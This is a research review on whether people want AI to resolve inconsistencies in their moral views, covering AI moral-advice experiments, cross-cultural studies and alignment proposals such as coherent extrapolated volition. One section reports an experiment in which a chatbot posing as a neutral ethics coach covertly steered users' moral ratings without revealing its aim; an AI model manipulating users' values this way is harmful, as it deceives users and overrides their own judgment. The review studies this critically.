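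To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The researchers suggest that users may be expressing a short-term preference that conflicts with their longer-term interests, in which case companies should be wary of training AI on their ratings. Alternatively, the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

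The ratings can't show which reading is right, because they record how users felt at the time. If the preference is only short-term, people should approve less once they have thought about it or lived with the result. If they really want to defer to the AI, they should still approve, and should say when calm that they want it to decide such things for them. Users also rated whole conversations, so a user may have approved of the sympathy and not the verdict. The ratings don't show how the same user would have rated a reply that left the decision to them.

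Even if people do want to defer to an AI on moral questions, they do not necessarily want it to make their views consistent. A woman who asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative wants an answer about him, and she may not welcome an AI asking whether she would use the same word for her own behaviour.

In a 2023 experiment reported in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing him. When the advice came from ChatGPT and included an argument, 70 percent of those advised to push thought it right, compared with 27 percent of those advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. The argument made no significant difference, whether the researchers attributed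 the advice to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that people find dilemmas burdensome, follow advice as an easy way out, and then justify this to themselves. Among those who followed the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible than those who thought the same words came from a moral advisor, although they considered ChatGPT less of a moral authority. This fits justification after the fact but doesn't establish it. The researchers did not record what participants thought before the advice, or whether they wanted any.

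The effect is strikingly large, given how firmly people usually hold their verdict on this case. If people find a contradiction in their own views uncomfortable in the same way as a dilemma, they may accept the first resolution an AI offers, and so let the AI decide how the contradiction is resolved.

### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

A judgment that someone gives right after reading advice may not last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested people again two weeks later. They recruited 53 people, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a judge taking a case although he is friends with the defendant.

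After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and secretly tried to change the rating. It aimed for a stricter judgment if the person had answered below 5 and a more lenient one if they had answered above 5. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Forty-seven people returned for the follow-up, and 26 of them had experienced persuasion in both directions. These are the average ratings for those 26:

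| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on the chatbot's instructions. Their views about how much the wrongdoers deserved punishment changed less consistently.

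The immediate effect is fairly convincing for such a small university sample, but the lasting effect is less convincing. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed showed no such drift just after the conversations, but by the follow-up two weeks later, those that had started high had fallen too. Teng and colleagues point out that the ratings the chatbot had lowered did not fall significantly further between the conversations and the follow-up, so their drop was not just a late drift. But some of them might have ended up nearly as low without the chatbot. Rokeach's experiments suggest that lasting change would not be unique to AI in any case.

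Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the persuasion, since participants found the persuasive and harmless chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak support, because people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. The researchers could have asked participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

The chatbot's method is more worrying than its success. It was instructed to act as an empathetic, neutral "ethics dialogue coach", to use questions and comparisons, and never to reveal which way it was steering the user. Lara and Deckers recommend a Socratic assistant because it leaves the conclusions to the user, and this chatbot would look much the same to the person using it. But questions can lead someone to a conclusion as surely as an argument can, and the person is more likely to think they reached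 it alone.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied that sense of ownership in Moscow. Their 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, either alone or after hearing other answers, which on 12 of the dilemmas went against what people normally say. The other answers came from six actors on a video call, an apparent AI that gave bare answers, or an apparent AI that added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. The "AI" was a set of recordings that a researcher played. Venerina and colleagues report that the AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the unanimous actors did, and that the AI without reasons influenced them less.

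Participants answered both aloud and on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56 percent of spoken answers differed from the private ones, so people often went along with the others without agreeing. With the reasoning AI, only 2.6 percent differed. Several people in that group said in interviews that the AI had guided them, but one still felt that "the authorship was mine".

Venerina and colleagues take the match between participants' spoken and private answers as evidence that the AI had really changed their minds. However, few people are embarrassed to contradict a machine, so the two sets of answers should match whether or not it persuaded them. Even with the AI that gave no reasons, which participants mostly dismissed, only 0.8 percent differed. The paper's measure of conformity is also confusing. The researchers measured how far participants' answers were from answers based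 on the control group's, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity, although they had designed the AI's answers to contradict the control group. The comparison between sources of influence therefore needs a clearer replication.

The two experiments seem to conflict on whether an AI's reasons matter. This may be because people want reasons mainly when they suspect the AI has made a mistake. Participants in Moscow heard strange answers to most of the dilemmas, and some who heard no reasons decided that the AI was badly trained. Krügel and colleagues' participants read a single piece of advice and had little cause to suspect a mistake.

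### What later approval can show

Suppose a chatbot persuades a man who saw little wrong with nepotism that it is seriously wrong, and he later says he is glad he changed his mind. He is judging the conversation by the view it gave him. If the chatbot had persuaded him that nepotism is harmless, he might have been equally glad to lose a needless scruple. If so, his being glad doesn't show which change he wanted, or whether he wanted one.

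In Sharma and colleagues' ratings, approval was above average even for conversations in which users had apparently come to believe something false, because those users had not noticed anything wrong. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values or made judgments that were not really their own. But the researchers often identified those cases by the users' expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation later may never return to say so.

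People can also approve of something other than the change. Participants who preferred a sycophantic AI mostly valued feeling understood, and a kind manner could win the same approval for almost any conclusion. Dissatisfaction is no more reliable as a sign of what people want. People rated the objective AI as less satisfying, but they might still want its help with an important decision, as they might choose a strict teacher before an exam.

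A better study would ask people, before the conversation, whether they wanted an AI to look for conflicts in their moral views, on which subjects, and what it should be allowed to do about them. As in the lottery experiments, the answers should have consequences and some of the options should be absurd. The researchers would then randomize which way the AI resolved each conflict. If people endorsed the result equally often whichever way the conflict was resolved, their endorsement would be poor evidence of what they had valued beforehand.

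Some weeks later, each person would see their original answers next to their new ones, along with the instructions the AI had followed. They could then choose which answers an AI should act on in future, even though nobody can return to an old belief on request. A comparison group that had thought about the same conflicts for the same time without an AI would show how much of the change was due to the AI.

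Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance, since transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. The interviews would catch some later regret, but only after the change had happened. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants before each decision whether they wanted to consult the AI. The researchers sometimes acted on the answer, which gave participants a reason to answer truthfully. Researchers could use the same method to study moral views.

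Asking people in advance also has a weakness, because they cannot know which arguments will convince them. A man might agree to have his views on nepotism examined without imagining that he would end up reporting his brother. If he had asked for the examination and still stood by the result after learning exactly how the AI persuaded him, that would be far better evidence than a thumbs up at the end of the chat.

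## How much do the answers differ between cultures?

Most participants in the experiments on AI and moral judgment lived in the United States or Britain, as did most of those in the older research on consistency. Psychologists call such samples WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. People elsewhere are inconsistent too. The wording of the disease problem swayed respondents in all 49 countries where Im and Chen tested it, and moral dumbfounding also occurred in Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern samples. But people in different cultures may contradict themselves equally often and still differ in how much they mind and in what they consider a contradiction.

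### Finding truth on both sides

In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction* (1999), the psychologists Kaiping Peng and Richard Nisbett made the best-known case that cultures differ in how they handle contradictions. They argued that when two claims seem to conflict, Americans tend to decide which one is right, while Chinese people tend to look for some truth in both. They called the second approach *dialectical thinking* and traced it to traditional Chinese beliefs that everything is constantly changing, that opposites exist together in everything, and that nothing makes sense apart from its relations to other things.

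Western philosophy has its own dialectical tradition, but in that tradition contradictions are temporary and lead to a synthesis. The search for reflective equilibrium likewise ends when no conflicts remain. A person who thinks contradiction is a permanent feature of the world might not see why the search should end there.

In one of Peng and Nisbett's studies, 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students at the University of Michigan wrote about two everyday conflicts, one between mothers and daughters with different values and the other between having fun and going to school. For the first conflict, 72 percent of the Chinese answers found fault on both sides and looked for a compromise, compared with 26 percent of the American answers. For the second, about half of the Chinese answers did so, compared with 12 percent of the American answers.

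The same students also chose between two arguments against Aristotle's view that heavier objects fall faster. Galileo's argument derives a contradiction from this view. A heavy object resting on a light one should fall faster than the heavy object alone, because the pair weighs more, but also slower, because the light object acts as a brake. The other argument, from context, was that Aristotle had ignored the surroundings, such as the wind. The students said which argument was more persuasive and which they liked more, then did the same for two arguments about God. Out of these four choices, the Chinese students favoured the argument from context 2.2 times on average and the Americans 1.6 times.

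The last study, with 102 students in Michigan and 136 in Beijing, came closest to showing people a contradiction. It used five pairs of research findings that seemed to conflict, for example on whether smokers tend to be thin. Some students read one finding from each pair, and others read both. Americans who read both rated the more plausible finding as more believable than Americans who read it alone. Chinese students who read both rated the more plausible finding lower and the less plausible one higher. Peng and Nisbett point out that both groups made a mistake, because evidence against a claim is no reason to believe it more.

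If this pattern extended to moral views, an AI that showed people a conflict between two of their judgments would tend to make users in some places surer of the judgment they already favoured, and users in other places less sure of both. Neither response is obviously what the person would settle on after reflection.

But the pattern may not extend that far. The paired findings were mostly about facts, and Peng and Nisbett chose pairs that could both be partly true, so looking for a middle way was often sensible. The disease problem has no middle way. The conflict between mothers and daughters is a disagreement between people, and the Chinese students may simply have given a mother's opinion more weight.

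The replication record is also mixed. Peng and Nisbett had reported that Chinese students liked paradoxical Yiddish proverbs more than American students did. Researchers who later showed the same proverbs to 53 students found that both groups preferred the paradoxical ones, with no difference between the groups. *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015) reports three further experiments, two based on Peng and Nisbett's and one new, and Eastern and Western participants behaved much alike in all three. But *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review that Peng co-wrote, concludes that substantial research has replicated and extended the core finding.

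Chinese tradition also treats contradiction as a problem. In a story from the third century BC, a man selling weapons boasts that nothing can pierce his shields and that his halberds can pierce anything. Someone asks what would happen if he used a halberd on one of the shields, and he has no answer. The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines the words for "halberd" and "shield."

The evidence is stronger for differences in how people describe themselves. *The Dialectical Self Around the World* (2026) combines 139 studies that used the Dialectical Self Scale, a questionnaire completed by 23,629 participants in 28 countries. Setionago (2026) reports in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change* that South Korea, Taiwan, Japan, China and Hong Kong had the highest scores. Several European and Latin American countries scored much lower. Scores had barely changed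 in two decades and were unrelated to how collectivist a country was. However, most participants were urban university students, and many countries contributed only one or a few studies.

A high score on this scale can mean several things, because respondents rate whether both sides of an argument can be right, whether they are willing to change their beliefs, and whether they adapt their behaviour to the circumstances. A person could do the last two and still have coherent moral principles. UC Santa Barbara, where two of the researchers studied, illustrates dialectical thinking with the acceptance that someone can be happy and sad at the same time. Feeling both is not a contradiction, just as it was not a contradiction for Sartre's student to feel bound both to stay and to go. The scale therefore partly measures tolerance of moral conflict, which an AI ought to leave alone in any culture.

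### Being different with different people

People can also be inconsistent by behaving one way with friends and another with their parents. Many Western psychologists have regarded a consistent self as a condition of mental health. Suh (2002), in *Culture, Identity Consistency, and Subjective Well-being*, found that Koreans' views of themselves varied more between situations than North Americans' did, and that their well-being depended less on being consistent. Other people thought well of consistent individuals in the United States but not in Korea.

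The psychologists Tammy English and Serena Chen compared Asian Americans with European Americans, so their results are about ethnic groups within one country, not people in East Asia. Asian Americans described their personalities less consistently from one relationship to another, but within a given relationship their descriptions were as stable over time as those of European Americans. For example, a person might consistently be talkative with friends and quiet with parents.

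European Americans who varied more between relationships felt less authentic and had worse relationships, but Asian Americans who varied more did not. In both groups, people who changed more over time within the *same* relationship felt less authentic and had worse relationships.

This suggests that people from different backgrounds might agree about some inconsistencies and not others. Most would probably think it a fault to choose differently between the same two kidney patients on different days. They might disagree about a woman who is strict with her colleagues about lateness and lenient with her cousins. If an AI treated both as errors, nearly everyone would agree with it about the first, but only some people would agree about the second. However, these studies measured personality traits, not moral judgments, so applying their findings to moral judgments is a guess.

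The contrast between East and West also looks less clear when researchers include more countries. Church, Alvarez and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Concept Consistency and Short-Term Stability in Eight Cultures*, asked 1,384 students in the United States, Australia, Mexico, Venezuela, the Philippines, Malaysia, China and Japan to rate themselves on 30 traits, first in general and then in each of five roles. In seven of the countries, students repeated the ratings about a month later.

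Students in every country saw themselves in substantially consistent ways across roles, and only the Japanese were clearly less consistent than the rest. The Chinese students did not score significantly lower than the Japanese on dialectical thinking, yet they were about as consistent as the Americans. Dialectical thinking helped explain why the Japanese differed from students in the other countries where the researchers could test this. Neither the strength of social norms nor how independent of others people felt helped explain the difference. So tolerance of contradiction may make some people's view of themselves more variable, but people in a country that scores high on it are not necessarily less consistent.

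Even these comparisons depend on translated questionnaires working the same way in every country. Church and colleagues tested this statistically and found that they could only partly justify comparing countries' average scores on dialectical thinking. Two groups equally comfortable with contradiction could get somewhat different scores because they read an item differently.

### Which differences matter

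Culture can also affect whether people see two cases as relevantly similar, which they must do before they can judge them inconsistently. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* (Takamatsu, Park and Matsuo, 2024) describes a study in which Chinese students judged strangers' illegal conduct harshly but forgave their own parents' misconduct. American students did not show this pattern. In one Confucian tradition, a son should conceal his father's wrongdoing out of love for him, even if he has to lie.

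Someone who believes that like cases deserve like treatment, whoever is involved, will see a double standard here. But a person who thinks duties depend on relationships has applied a single standard, in which being someone's son is morally relevant. An AI could describe the two verdicts and ask about them, but presenting them as a contradiction would mean taking a side in an old dispute between ethical traditions.

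Takamatsu and colleagues suggest that dialectical thinking may help people in East Asia accept a moral choice that honours one value and violates another, but they do not test this hypothesis. They mainly argue that East Asia does not have one moral outlook. They think Chinese morality centres on duties to parents, which extend to friends and colleagues, while Japanese morality separates a small circle of intimates from the public, whom one should above all avoid disturbing. In one comparison, Japanese students cared more about not annoying people in public, while Korean students cared more about protecting individual rights.

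Cultures also differ in how much weight they give to intentions. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) discusses an experiment in ten societies. In one story, a man puts insecticide in a local water supply, wrongly believing it is safe. In Los Angeles, people treated a reasonable mistake like this as an almost complete excuse. People in most of the other societies did not, and in some they judged him nearly as harshly as if he had known it was poison.

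Barrett and Saxe argue against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intentions. Every society in the experiment accepted some excuses for hitting someone, such as self-defence, and the weight people gave to intentions varied about as much between stories as between societies. In parts of Madagascar, for instance, people believe that incest brings crop failure and death whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they distinguish carefully between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and on purpose.

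The Malagasy villagers have a reason for the difference between these two attitudes. They believe incest harms everyone, regardless of what the couple intended. An outsider, or an AI trained mostly on outsiders' writing, might miss this reason and flag the attitudes as inconsistent. Disputing the belief about crop failure would correct a factual belief, not remove a contradiction. American and European law also holds people liable for some harms they neither intended nor foresaw.

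### Hypocrisy and the true self

People judge those who fail to practise what they preach more harshly in some cultures than in others. In *Hypocrisy and Culture*, Effron and colleagues (2018) compared *independent* cultures, where people think of themselves mainly as separate individuals, with *interdependent* ones, where they define themselves more by their relationships. Americans condemned a wrongdoer more if he had preached against what he did. People in Indonesia, India and Japan did too, but the preaching affected their judgments less.

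A likely reason is that people in interdependent cultures more readily see the preaching as an attempt to help. A father who smokes and tells his children never to start can look like a hypocrite, or like someone trying to spare them his own mistake. An AI that pointed out the gap between a man's words and his conduct would probably be making a more serious accusation in the United States than in Indonesia. But Americans wouldn't necessarily be more eager to have the gap pointed out, because the participants were judging other people, and someone who despises hypocrisy has more reason not to want to discover it in himself.

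Belief in a fundamentally good true self seems to vary less between cultures. De Freitas and colleagues (2018) compared people in the United States, Russia, Singapore and Colombia to test whether the belief is peculiar to the West. Participants in all four countries tended to attribute morally good changes to a person's true self, and to about the same degree. The effect also appeared among Americans with a low opinion of humanity.

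People in many places may therefore be open to a moral change that feels like becoming who they really are. But they may disagree about which changes those are, as American liberals and conservatives do. If a woman stopped covering for her dishonest father after talking to an AI, some observers would say she was acting with integrity, while others would say she no longer understood her duty as a daughter.

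### What people want from AI

Culture also seems to influence what people want an AI to be. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge et al., 2024) surveyed European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people about their ideal AI. Compared with European Americans, the Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to feel connected to it. They were also more willing to let an AI have influence of its own. The African American respondents resembled the European Americans in some ways and the Chinese in others, so comparing only the two countries would have hidden some of the variation. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it was about AI in general. People who want an AI to influence how a household runs may not want it to influence moral questions.

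A newer analysis, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), covers more countries but is based on a less specific question. It examined short texts in which 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote the core principles they would give an AI. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent. People most often rejected an AI that influences users or is biased, which 18 percent opposed and only 12 people welcomed.

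Some of the objectors wanted the AI to leave decisions to the user, which suggests they would more readily accept an AI that points out a contradiction than one that resolves it. Others worried about political or commercial bias, so not all of the 18 percent reject moral guidance. A few respondents wanted guidance, including one who thought an AI should "guide every human being in a good way". Another wanted answers that fitted their religious views, and would presumably not want those views revised.

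Nobody asked for "inner harmony", the value on the researchers' list closest to a request for more coherent values. Its absence means little, because people were asked how an AI should behave, not what it should do for the user's own values. Their answers averaged 40 words, and they wrote whatever came to mind first.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found some regional differences. People from German-speaking Europe were 21 percentage points more likely than others to want an AI to be careful, for example by admitting uncertainty. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. None of the differences they single out concerned influence over users. They describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, and two people who independently classified a sample of the answers agreed only moderately.

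The sample was also narrower than the number of countries suggests. All the respondents were English-speaking online workers, and the researchers acknowledge having little coverage of Africa, South America and Asia. These data therefore can't show whether Chinese people's greater openness to AI influence in the 2024 surveys holds more widely.

Differences within countries can be as large as those between them. In the same analysis, people with a graduate degree were 12 percentage points more likely than others to want a careful AI, and men were 12 or 13 points less likely than others to want a friendly or caring one. Zheng and colleagues found that religious Americans ask chatbots for moral advice more often than other Americans do. A user's country would be a rather weak guide to whether that user wants an AI's opinion.

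People in different countries can also agree on a word but mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe research in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all wanted AI in education to be accessible. The Nigerians meant that its output should be good, while the Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to each student. The meaning of "consistent" could easily vary in a similar way. The word can suggest fairness or logic to one person and rigidity or even immaturity to another, which is how the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama think consistency can look in interdependent cultures.

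The experiments on how people respond to AI moral advice are hard to compare across cultures. Advice from AI shifted people's moral judgments in Britain and the United States, chatbots shifted students' judgments in Hong Kong, and recordings that passed for an AI appeared to do the same in Moscow. But the researchers used different dilemmas, kinds of advice and measures, so a larger effect in one place could be due to either the culture or the study design.

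None of these studies asked people in several cultures whether they want their values made coherent. A study that did would need to describe particular inconsistencies instead of relying on a translated word. Researchers could ask people whether they would want to know that they had answered the same question differently last week, excused in a parent what they condemned in a stranger, or broken a rule they teach their children. Researchers could then ask whether people consider each inconsistency a fault and what an AI should be allowed to do about it. People in Seoul and Chicago might give similar answers about the changed answer but quite different ones about excusing a parent.

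## What follows for proposals to align AI with people's reflective values?

A designer who wants one AI to serve people in both Seoul and Chicago has to decide what it should do when their moral views differ, or when one person's views contradict each other. Some researchers would have the AI work out what people would want if they had thought further, and act on that, instead of writing any particular moral view into it.

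### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this second sense his *volition*. A very powerful AI would estimate, or "extrapolate", the volitions of everyone alive and act where they agree. Yudkowsky sets eight conditions on how it should do this:

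- "Knew more": the AI goes by what Fred would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.
- "Thought faster": Fred might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show him a simpler way that he would prefer. The AI goes by the simpler way.
- "Were more the people we wished we were": Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so the AI does not count it as part of his volition.
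- "Had grown up farther together": the AI predicts how people would develop in each other's company, because nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.
- "Converges rather than diverges": where the AI cannot predict what people would decide, it keeps their options open and waits for them.
- "Cohere rather than interfere": the AI looks for strong agreement instead of counting votes. A weak, confused preference held by 60 percent of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.
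- "Extrapolated as we wish": the AI considers only those desires and traits that people would want it to consider.
- "Interpreted as we wish": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

The "coherent" in "coherent extrapolated volition" refers to agreement between people. Yudkowsky calls contradictions within one person *muddle* and gives muddled wishes less weight. The AI therefore doesn't have to repair all of Fred's contradictions, though greater knowledge and clearer thinking would presumably remove some of them. It also shouldn't manufacture agreement. If humanity turns out to want nothing coherent, Yudkowsky thinks the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

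The seventh condition is the most relevant to whether people want their inconsistencies resolved. If people would not wish an AI to make their moral views consistent, an AI that followed the proposal faithfully would leave them inconsistent. But what people *would* wish may differ from what they tell a survey now, and the AI needs some way to extrapolate them before it can determine how they would like to be extrapolated. Yudkowsky would start with the present person, ask what they would count as wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, and then repeat the question from there.

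Each repetition may lead further from the actual person, and Yudkowsky calls this separation *distance*. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the conclusion once someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would first need long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Distant selves should therefore find it easier to forbid things than to demand them. If people's remote future selves placed enormous value on cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecake.

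Yudkowsky meant this as a first step. The AI would provide what he calls "emergency first aid", and people's extrapolated wishes could then replace it or shut it down. He was also tentative about the theory, and wrote that he might abandon it within a year.

### Indirect normativity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it as the idea that we might teach an AI good methods for ethics even if we cannot teach it our values.

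The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. His *Indirect decision theory* gives the basic idea: a world is as good as he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The 2012 version aimed to define this judgment as the output of a computer program that would take an extremely long time to run. Nobody would run the program, so the AI would have to reason about what it would output and act accordingly.

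Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. An AI could be capable enough to gain power and still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. The definition also relies on the decisions of hypothetical people in circumstances very unlike anyone's real life. And because it starts from one person's judgment, an AI could not get around that person's contradictions by looking for points on which other people agree.

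### Reflective equilibrium for language models

More recent proposals apply similar ideas to existing language models. Matthew Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that the way these models are trained already resembles reflective equilibrium. He compares the text from which a model first learns to a person's unfiltered moral reactions. When people rate the model's answers, they filter those reactions into something like considered judgments. The model's resulting habits of response correspond to principles, and ethical theory, law and science serve as the background theories.

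Brophy's main criticism of Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, is that the adjustment runs in only one direction. The model criticises and revises its own answers by the standards of a written "constitution". As Brophy describes it, the developers may choose those standards and keep them fixed, whereas reflective equilibrium allows a good judgment about a case to overturn a principle. Suppose a rule against discussing lethal doses makes a model refuse to help a nurse check a prescription. Under Brophy's approach, the developers would consider narrowing the rule as well as retraining the model to apply it better.

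Brophy suggests several ways to build in this kind of revision. A model could periodically reconsider its judgments in light of new cases, models with different moral outlooks could debate one another, or a model could report how its answers to a type of question had changed and why a reasonable person might change them. These are sketches that he did not test.

The comparison is imperfect. Brophy counts drafts of the constitution among the considered judgments, and the finished constitution among both the principles and the background theories. A background theory is supposed to have independent support, so that it can expose errors in the judgments and principles. A document that a company wrote to express its principles can't do that. Brophy also accepts that a language model has no moral convictions to revise, which means that the designers do the real reflecting. His method would make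 an AI's conduct more coherent without changing the user's views, so users would only have to accept an AI shaped by somebody else's reflective equilibrium, which is much less than they would have to accept under Yudkowsky's proposal.

### Learning one person's values through conversation

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, involve the user directly. Companies commonly train a model on the pooled ratings of many people, which can drown out minority views. Blair and colleagues instead built a system that learns what one person means by a value such as respect:

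1. The system shows the person a varied set of examples of an AI agent's behaviour. The person says whether each is respectful, and why.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others they might consider. The person responds, and can go back and revise their earlier answers.
3. The system asks about the example it is least sure how to classify.
4. A language model reads the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour on the person's behalf.

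In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched a simulated agent pick apples among other agents' orchards. They talked to the system for 16 minutes on average, and seven went back to revise their answers. Each then labelled 50 scenes as respectful or not, and the researchers compared some of these labels with the system's predictions. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare.

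| Percentage correct | Respect in the orchard | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| System with reflective conversation | 68 | 65 |
| Same kind of system without it | 59 | 53 |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own answers | 59 | 79 |
| Small neural network trained on everyone's answers | 48 | 77 |

The first column uses a measure that adjusts for one label being more common than the other. Guessing would score about 50 percent in both columns.

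The conversation improved predictions in both studies, although the second was very small and its result was borderline (p = .05). The system needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. But in the second study, where people agreed more with each other, an ordinary network with more data did much better. Pooling everyone's answers failed for respect because people meant different things by it. They used 12 different features to judge it, and only one pair of participants used exactly the same set.

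Participants labelled the test scenes after talking to the system, and several said that its suggestions had changed their idea of respect. The system may have predicted their labels better partly because it had steered them towards features it had proposed. To separate learning from steering, the researchers would need labels from before the conversation, or a second group whose system suggested different features. Blair and colleagues regard the changes as people constructing their preferences through reflection. They may be right, but a person who adopts a suggestion after a quarter of an hour may not keep it.

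### What the proposals assume

If an AI acted on people's reflective values and described this as serving those people, it would rely on four assumptions about them. The table lists each assumption with the most closely related evidence.

| Assumption | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| People care about consistency | In the lottery experiments, people usually wanted to follow rules of consistent choice, but many left their own violations in place. |
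| Reflection leads somewhere stable | The order of the trolley cases swayed philosophers' verdicts even when they had to stop and reflect. |
| People would endorse the result | In the 2022 surveys, average support for most mechanisms stayed positive when people imagined a wise society ruling against them on abortion. |
| People would let an AI do the work | Support in those surveys fell when AIs made society's decisions, but people preferred an assistant that acted on its users' considered wishes to one that simply followed their values. |

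The last assumption may depend on how much of the work the AI does. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, asked 12 academic researchers to keep a diary of moments when a language model's response did not fit the situation. The participants then discussed in workshops what they would like to do about these moments. They wanted to interpret and adjust the model's behaviour, and sometimes deliberately not to engage with it. They experienced the problems less as breaches of abstract values than as surprising answers, failed tasks or social missteps. The workshops were about how users wanted to participate, so they could hardly show that people would rather leave everything to the AI. Still, the wish to disengage suggests that people may not want to discuss their values every time a model gets something wrong.

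### Thirty-two ways to be consistent

Even if people wanted consistent views, that would not tell an AI which consistent views to give them. Imagine a man who holds all of these:

| One judgment | A judgment that clashes with it |
|---|---|
| Age should never affect who gets medical care. | A scarce kidney should go to the 20-year-old, not the 80-year-old. |
| Farming pigs for meat is acceptable. | Farming dogs in the same way would be wrong. |
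| His own white lies are harmless. | His sister's white lies are wrong. |
| He must ruin his suit to save a drowning child. | He may buy a new suit when the money could save a child abroad. |
| He should cover up his father's tax fraud. | People should report a stranger's tax fraud. |

Suppose he accepts that he has no good reason for treating the two sides of any pair differently. He can settle each of the five pairs in favour of either judgment, independently of the others, so he could end up with any of 2⁵ = 32 consistent sets of views. In one, he eats pork with a clear conscience, lies when it suits him, spends his money on clothes and overlooks everybody's tax fraud. In another, he is a scrupulously honest vegetarian who gives generously and reports his father's tax fraud.

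Picking one outcome takes five decisions, and consistency alone doesn't determine any of them. If two people started with this man's views and settled each pair at random, they would agree on all five only once in 32 times, and on average they would disagree on two and a half.

The true number could be higher or lower. If he might also discover a relevant difference in any pair and keep both judgments, each pair would have three possible results, making 3⁵ = 243. But a single principle can settle several pairs. If he decided to be equally strict about all dishonesty, including his own family's, that would settle both the white lies and the tax fraud. Treating those two pairs as one decision leaves 2⁴ = 16 outcomes.

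Brophy thinks people can compare rival equilibria much as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how well they fit the facts and how simple they are. This would rule out some of the 32. But a scientist values simplicity partly because simple theories have a good record of predicting observations, and moral views have no comparable record. How much the man should give up for a simpler outlook is itself a moral question.

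An AI could instead side with whichever judgment in each pair he holds more firmly, as people seem to do with the trolley cases. It would then have to predict accurately which one that is. If it were right about each pair 80 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### Which idealised self?

Alternatively, the AI could ask which outcome an ideal version of the man would choose. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to the idea that a person's values are whatever an ideal version of them would value, but he doubts that this picks out a single answer. If people had a clear list of goals in their heads, an ideal self would just be better at pursuing them. But people's values are a jumble, so the procedure that produces the ideal self also determines what that self wants. Carlsmith considers three ways of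 choosing the procedure.

One option is to choose how to idealise a person's values without consulting them, for example by giving their ideal self complete information. But a mind that could hold all that information would be almost unrecognisable, and the order in which it learned things might affect what it came to value. Information alone also doesn't determine how much weight each value deserves.

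The second is to rely on the person's present views about how to reflect. These views can conflict with one another, as other moral views do, and they may be mistaken.

The third is to use the views about reflection that the person would hold after ideal reflection. This is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. It is also too easy to satisfy, because successful brainwashing could leave its victim convinced that brainwashing was the right way to reflect.

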